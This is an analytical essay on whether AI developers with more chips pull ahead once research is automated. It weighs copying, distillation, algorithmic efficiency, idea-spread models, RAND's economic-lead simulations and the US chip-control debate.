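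These companies could try to find better algorithms than the leaders have. A shortage of compute gives them a reason to take risks on methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek invented several such methods. But the larger labs can run more experiments and pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Labs with plenty of compute developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks smaller developers are more likely to innovate slowly than quickly.

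Developers with fewer chips can copy advances much faster than they can invent them. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, and several labs followed within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is very speculative. Copying doesn't always require detailed instructions. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team got fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only its general design. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

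A copied idea still takes time and chips to use. If the developer copying it needs a three-month training run, its rival has three months to move further ahead. Larger labs can also copy smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't learn everything they need from others.

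Distillation is probably the most effective shortcut. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Researchers needed only about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models. But the gains vary greatly between skills. The distilled version with 7 billion parameters scored 93% on a set of math problems, compared with R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A developer that judged distillation by the math test would greatly overestimate the general ability it had gained.

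Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's compute several times as effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distillation also gives no way to overtake the leader, and the leader can keep its best models private or sell them only to selected customers.

Even so, developers with a tenth of the compute have not been falling steadily behind. Epoch AI finds that open models have stayed a roughly constant time behind the frontier, which means they are improving about as fast as the leading models. The analysis of a tenfold cut in compute predicted that they would improve only about a sixth as fast.

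One explanation is that progress depends on how fast a developer's chip stock grows as well as on its size. If two developers both quadruple their compute every year, and one starts with a tenth as much, the smaller one will always have the compute that the larger one had about 20 months earlier. If they learned nothing from each other, we might expect its progress to lag by the same amount. On cybersecurity tests, the best open model is only six or seven months behind. Copying and distillation could account for most of the difference, although benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are.

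Epoch AI similarly suspects that the capability gap has been fairly stable because the compute gap has been. But the gap in training compute between US and Chinese models has widened somewhat, and the models with the most training compute aren't always the best. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size.

A small developer that matches a larger one's pace by copying its discoveries might not have made them as quickly on its own. Copying therefore makes the effect of chips on research look smaller than it is, so the followers' record is weaker evidence against that effect. Copying also makes the effect less useful to the developer that pays for the chips, because its competitors share the benefit.

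### Why a cleaner test is hard

A more reliable test would need more developers. With only three, a ranking by chips would match a ranking by progress one time in six by chance. The companies also differ in staff, management, data and research methods, and three companies are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of chips.

A lab with a better model also attracts customers and investors, whose money lets it rent more chips. If the lab with the best model eventually had the most chips, its success could be part of the reason. Comparing each lab's chip stock with its *later* progress would help separate the effect of chips on progress from the effect of progress on chips, but would require several years of reliable data.

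Such data may become easier to get. Anthropic now publishes three measurements, including how it allocates its compute, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen over time. As Kaplan points out, this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A loss curve also shows the result of research without showing how many chips went into it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

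A developer might also choose to progress more slowly than its chips allow. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down during METR's investigation. If a developer with many chips slowed down, its slower progress would reflect its policy rather than the value of its chips.

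People still direct the research, which is the biggest difference between today's record and the scenario forecasters have in mind. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At DeepMind, people are involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes.

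## Would the developer with the most chips pull ahead once research is automated?

Suppose AI does all the research at two developers that differ only in their chip stocks. One has 2 million H100-equivalents and the other has 1 million.

### Twice the researchers and twice the experiments

Both developers use a quarter of their chips to run AI researchers and a quarter for experiments, and each H100-equivalent runs one researcher. The larger developer then has 500,000 researchers and 500,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, while the smaller one has 250,000 of each.

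The larger developer has twice the research input of the smaller one, whatever the elasticity of substitution. In the formula for σ, doubling both E and N multiplies the total inside the brackets by 2^((σ−1)/σ), and the exponent outside the brackets turns this factor back into 2. Economists call this property constant returns to scale.

A shortage of experiments therefore limits what extra copies can achieve but doesn't weaken the advantage of having more chips, because experiments also run on chips. At σ = 0.5, doubling only the number of researchers multiplies research input by 1.33, while doubling the chips multiplies it by 2.

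Research speed rises less than proportionally with research input because of parallelization losses. Doubling the input multiplies speed by 2^λ, or about 1.4 at λ = 0.5. Gan (2026) makes the same assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a leader and a follower in AI. Under that assumption, a developer with half the compute has 71% of the research capacity.

If the two developers start at the same point, keep the chips they have and learn nothing from each other, the larger one progresses 1.4 times as fast at every stage. After a year, it has reached a point that the smaller one will reach five months later, and its lead keeps growing.

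The smaller developer could still finish first if it automated its research early enough. Suppose the smaller developer would need 12 months to get from full automation to a much higher level of capability, and the larger one 8.5 months. The smaller one would then finish first with a head start of more than 3.5 months. If the same progress took the smaller developer only four months, a head start of five weeks would be enough. Who automates first therefore matters more when research moves faster after automation.

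Constant returns may also fail if the larger developer uses its extra chips to train bigger models. If its models are twice as big as its rival's, each near-frontier experiment also takes twice as much compute, so it can run no more of them than its rival can. It would have a better model but might not discover algorithms any faster.

### Better software on fewer chips

Now suppose the smaller developer's software lets each chip run four times as many researchers. It then has 1 million researchers, twice as many as the larger developer, but still half the experiment compute. The table shows the smaller developer's research input relative to the larger developer's, with researchers and experiments weighted equally.

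| σ | Same split of chips | Smaller developer's best split |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The better software exactly makes up for the missing chips when σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the smaller developer stays behind, though it can recover some of the loss by moving chips from running automated researchers to running experiments.

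If the smaller developer's experiments also need only a quarter of the compute, its research input is twice its rival's at any σ.

A fourfold lead is plausible, since it amounts to about a year of progress at the rate Eth and Davidson estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found even larger differences in how efficiently developers turn training compute into scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Within a single company, some models could be more than 40 times as efficient as others.

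These differences mattered much less at the frontier, where training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Between the first and last periods in the data, the best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

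Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, when frontier training runs were growing extremely quickly. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's more recent models mainly to algorithms. A high score on one test may also reflect training aimed at that test, which wouldn't help a model do research.

### Ideas spread, but chips don't

A software lead lasts only while rivals can't copy it. Ideas can reach them through publications, employees who change jobs, theft, or training on another model's answers. RAND, a US policy research organization, notes that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than a finished model. A company can keep the model on a few secured servers, but the insights are in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a conversation.

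*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards (2026)* found that at 10 of the 12 developers studied, new models improved most in the areas where the developer had been furthest behind its best rival. This pattern is consistent with copying, and it remained after accounting for how good the developer's models were overall. But it could also arise without copying, because developers may work hardest on their weaknesses and a score that is low by chance tends to be followed by a higher one.

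Gan's model shows how the spread of ideas changes a race. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap to the leader. A wider gap gives it more to copy, so if the leader is faster, the lead grows only until copying makes up the difference in speed:

**lead = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap closed each month**

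Gan set this share at 10.6% a month to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. He didn't measure it. The table shows where the lead would settle, in months of the leader's progress, assuming λ = 0.5 and constant research speeds.

| Follower's chips, relative to the leader's | Speed of its own research | Lead if 10.6% of the gap closes each month | Lead if 5.3% closes |
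|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 2.8 months | 5.5 months |
| A quarter | 50% | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| A tenth | 32% | 6.4 months | 13 months |

If the developer with fewer chips can copy the leader's ideas, the leader keeps a steady lead instead of one that widens forever. Halving the rate at which ideas spread doubles the lead. Automation could make this lead matter much more, even if each developer's chips stayed the same. If research went ten times as fast at both developers and ideas still took as long to spread, a lead of 2.8 months would equal 28 months of progress at the old pace.

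The speed at which advances spread could also change. Automated researchers might be very good at working out how a rival's model was built, but a leader could slow the spread by using its best models internally and delaying their release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* finds that the longer it takes for rivals to see a company's internal progress, the larger the lead the company can build before they respond.

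Copying helps a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. In one of Gan's examples, the leader stops for three years while the follower keeps working and passes it. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability.

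Developers can also learn from each other. If both learn the same technique and it helps them equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI points out that some techniques favor the larger developer. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a developer with few chips gains less from it.

### A larger share for research

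The smaller developer can also move chips from customers to research. But if the larger developer uses half its chips for research, the smaller one would have to use all of its chips to match it. If the larger one uses 30%, the smaller one needs 60%.

As AI researchers become more useful, both the larger and the smaller developer will probably devote a larger share of their chips to research, which leaves the smaller one less room to catch up by outdoing its rival's share. Using more chips for research also gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. A government could replace that revenue, so this strategy suits a national project better than a private company.

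A larger developer might lose its advantage by choosing to slow down. In Gan's calibration, the larger developer could cut research from 50% of its compute to less than 1% without being overtaken, but that result depends on the follower getting 81% of its initial progress from copying. A follower with equally good software and half as many chips, using half of them for research, would overtake the larger developer if the larger developer kept using less than a quarter of its own chips for research.

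### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

A lead in AI might also bring in money for more chips, which would change the chip ratio. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this possibility for two competing economies. In the model, the income gap between them depends on how far the leader is ahead in AI quality, AI use across its economy, and amount of hardware. It also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories, when investment responds slowly.

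When hardware isn't scarce, two equations describe what happens after the initial advantage fades:

**change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × usage gap**

**change in usage gap = c × quality gap + d × usage gap**

Here *a* is negative if the follower tends to catch up in quality and positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. The usage gap always tends to close by itself, so *d* is negative. The other two terms create a feedback loop: *b* measures how much companies learn from using AI, and *c* measures how much better AI increases its use. The leader's advantage fades only if both of these conditions hold:

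- **a + d < 0**
- **a × d > b × c**

Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2 a year, so each gap would shrink by almost a fifth a year on its own. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *ad* is 0.04 and *bc* is only 0.01, so the lead fades. If *b* and *c* are both 0.9, *bc* rises to 0.81, which is greater than *ad*, and even a small lead grows. A lead can therefore become permanent without AI that improves itself.

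Scarce hardware slows the leader down at first, since it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But if it spends enough of its extra income on chips, it can use more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower can't afford to invest as much.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying inputs and initial advantages that lasted from 3 to 24 months. The two economies converged in only about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the initial advantage from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations with a gap that large from 46% to 62%. The longer advantage hardly changed the share that converged.

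In 96% of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, *a* was positive. The follower could do little to stop the leader in these cases. Sytsma tested a set of measures that slowed the leader's technology, learning and hardware investment once the leader earned five times as much as the follower. At medium strength, they prevented the hundredfold gap in 6% of the cases where *a* was positive and 68% of the others.

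These percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight simulations start with a positive *a*. The top of the range also assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra research speed after its ideas spread, a figure Sytsma chose for simplicity. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast ideas spread, which nobody has measured well.

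The model also has no direct link from hardware to AI quality. In the model, more chips improve AI only by letting the economy use more of it, and their role in running AI researchers and experiments is only implicit in *a*. Modeling that role explicitly would probably make the leader's hardware more important. More broadly, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy paper lists whether one actor can gain a decisive lead as one of its five main uncertainties.

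### The case for compute

*Anthropic's 2028 (2026)* calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. It argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it. Finding them takes experiments, so a developer with more chips finds more improvements, and "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The essay argues that this cycle gets faster once AI does the research. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly expects a self-reinforcing cycle that makes it harder for other countries to catch up.

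The essay describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In the first, the United States enforces its chip controls more strictly and stops Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. American AI is then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese developers keep getting American chips and copying American models, and stay only a few months behind.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At λ = 0.5, that would make American research 3.3 times as fast. In the simple model of how ideas spread, if 10.6% of the gap closed each month, the lead would settle at about 6.6 months. For a lead of 12 to 24 months, that monthly rate would have to fall to between 5.8% and 2.9%. On these assumptions, chips alone wouldn't produce the first scenario, and the United States would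 also have to stop roughly half to three-quarters of the copying.

This is consistent with the argument in Anthropic's essay, where Anthropic calls for both kinds of measure. But the essay doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months from a model, and Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

### The case for secrets, talent and an early lead

In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the leading labs' algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He expected algorithms to become several orders of magnitude more efficient before AI reached human level, and the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He also expected existing methods to run out of training data, so a rival without the next breakthrough might not be able to use its extra chips effectively.

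If he is right about the size of this advantage, it would easily outweigh a twofold difference in chips. A developer with half its rival's chips, but software ten times as efficient for both researchers and experiments, would have five times the research input. But the developer would keep this advantage only if it kept its secrets, and Aschenbrenner thought labs were leaking them. He was most worried that China might steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, which would erase any American lead. Even then, China would have to run the stolen model on its own chips.

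Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues the opposite, that AI companies don't have many important secrets, since openly available models aren't far behind despite using less compute and worse data. That is some evidence against a tenfold advantage, but it doesn't rule one out. Followers might be close because the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared.

A different argument is that discovering algorithms doesn't take many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation for training, because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation. Barnett concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic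 progress in rival countries.

This shows that small developers can make important discoveries, but not how quickly. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out most failed ideas and much of the later testing in larger models. A developer with twice the chips can try more ideas and reject the bad ones sooner, even if the successful idea needs only eight chips. The computation used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continued, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still far fewer than a large developer has.

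Human talent matters less directly once AI does all the research, but it could determine who automates research first and how good the first automated researchers are. Talented people also carry ideas between companies. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so a rival might learn them by hiring one of those people.

Epoch AI expects frontier companies to run more of the best AI researchers, so an early lead in capability could grow even if the gap in compute stays the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* predicts instead that rivals will soon match whatever an early leader can do. Rivals have caught up quickly so far, but mostly by copying models that the leaders released.

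### The debate over chip controls

These disagreements have moved into US policy. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, the main question is whether fully automated research would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a short time to use its compute advantage. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents see self-improving AI as another step in normal development, and think tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner.

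Rhodium Group estimates how US policy would change the ratio between compute installed in the United States and compute available to Chinese firms. The last column converts Rhodium's 2030 figures into research speeds at λ = 0.5.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | US research speed relative to China's, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American compute | 7 | 3 to 5 | 1.7 to 2.2 times |
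| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 5 to 17 | 2.2 to 4.1 times |

The ranges for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production. If it expands rapidly, the United States would have about the same ratio under strict controls as it would under the looser policy if China's expansion went badly. The speeds treat each country as one developer and leave out copying, so they are a poor guide to any particular company's speed.

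Supporters of controls also argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. In Gan's model, the leader needs a smaller lead to pause development if its rival has less compute. Suppose ideas don't spread and the leader wants to be able to pause for about seven months before its rival catches up. It needs to be 11.6 months ahead of a rival with the same compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much.
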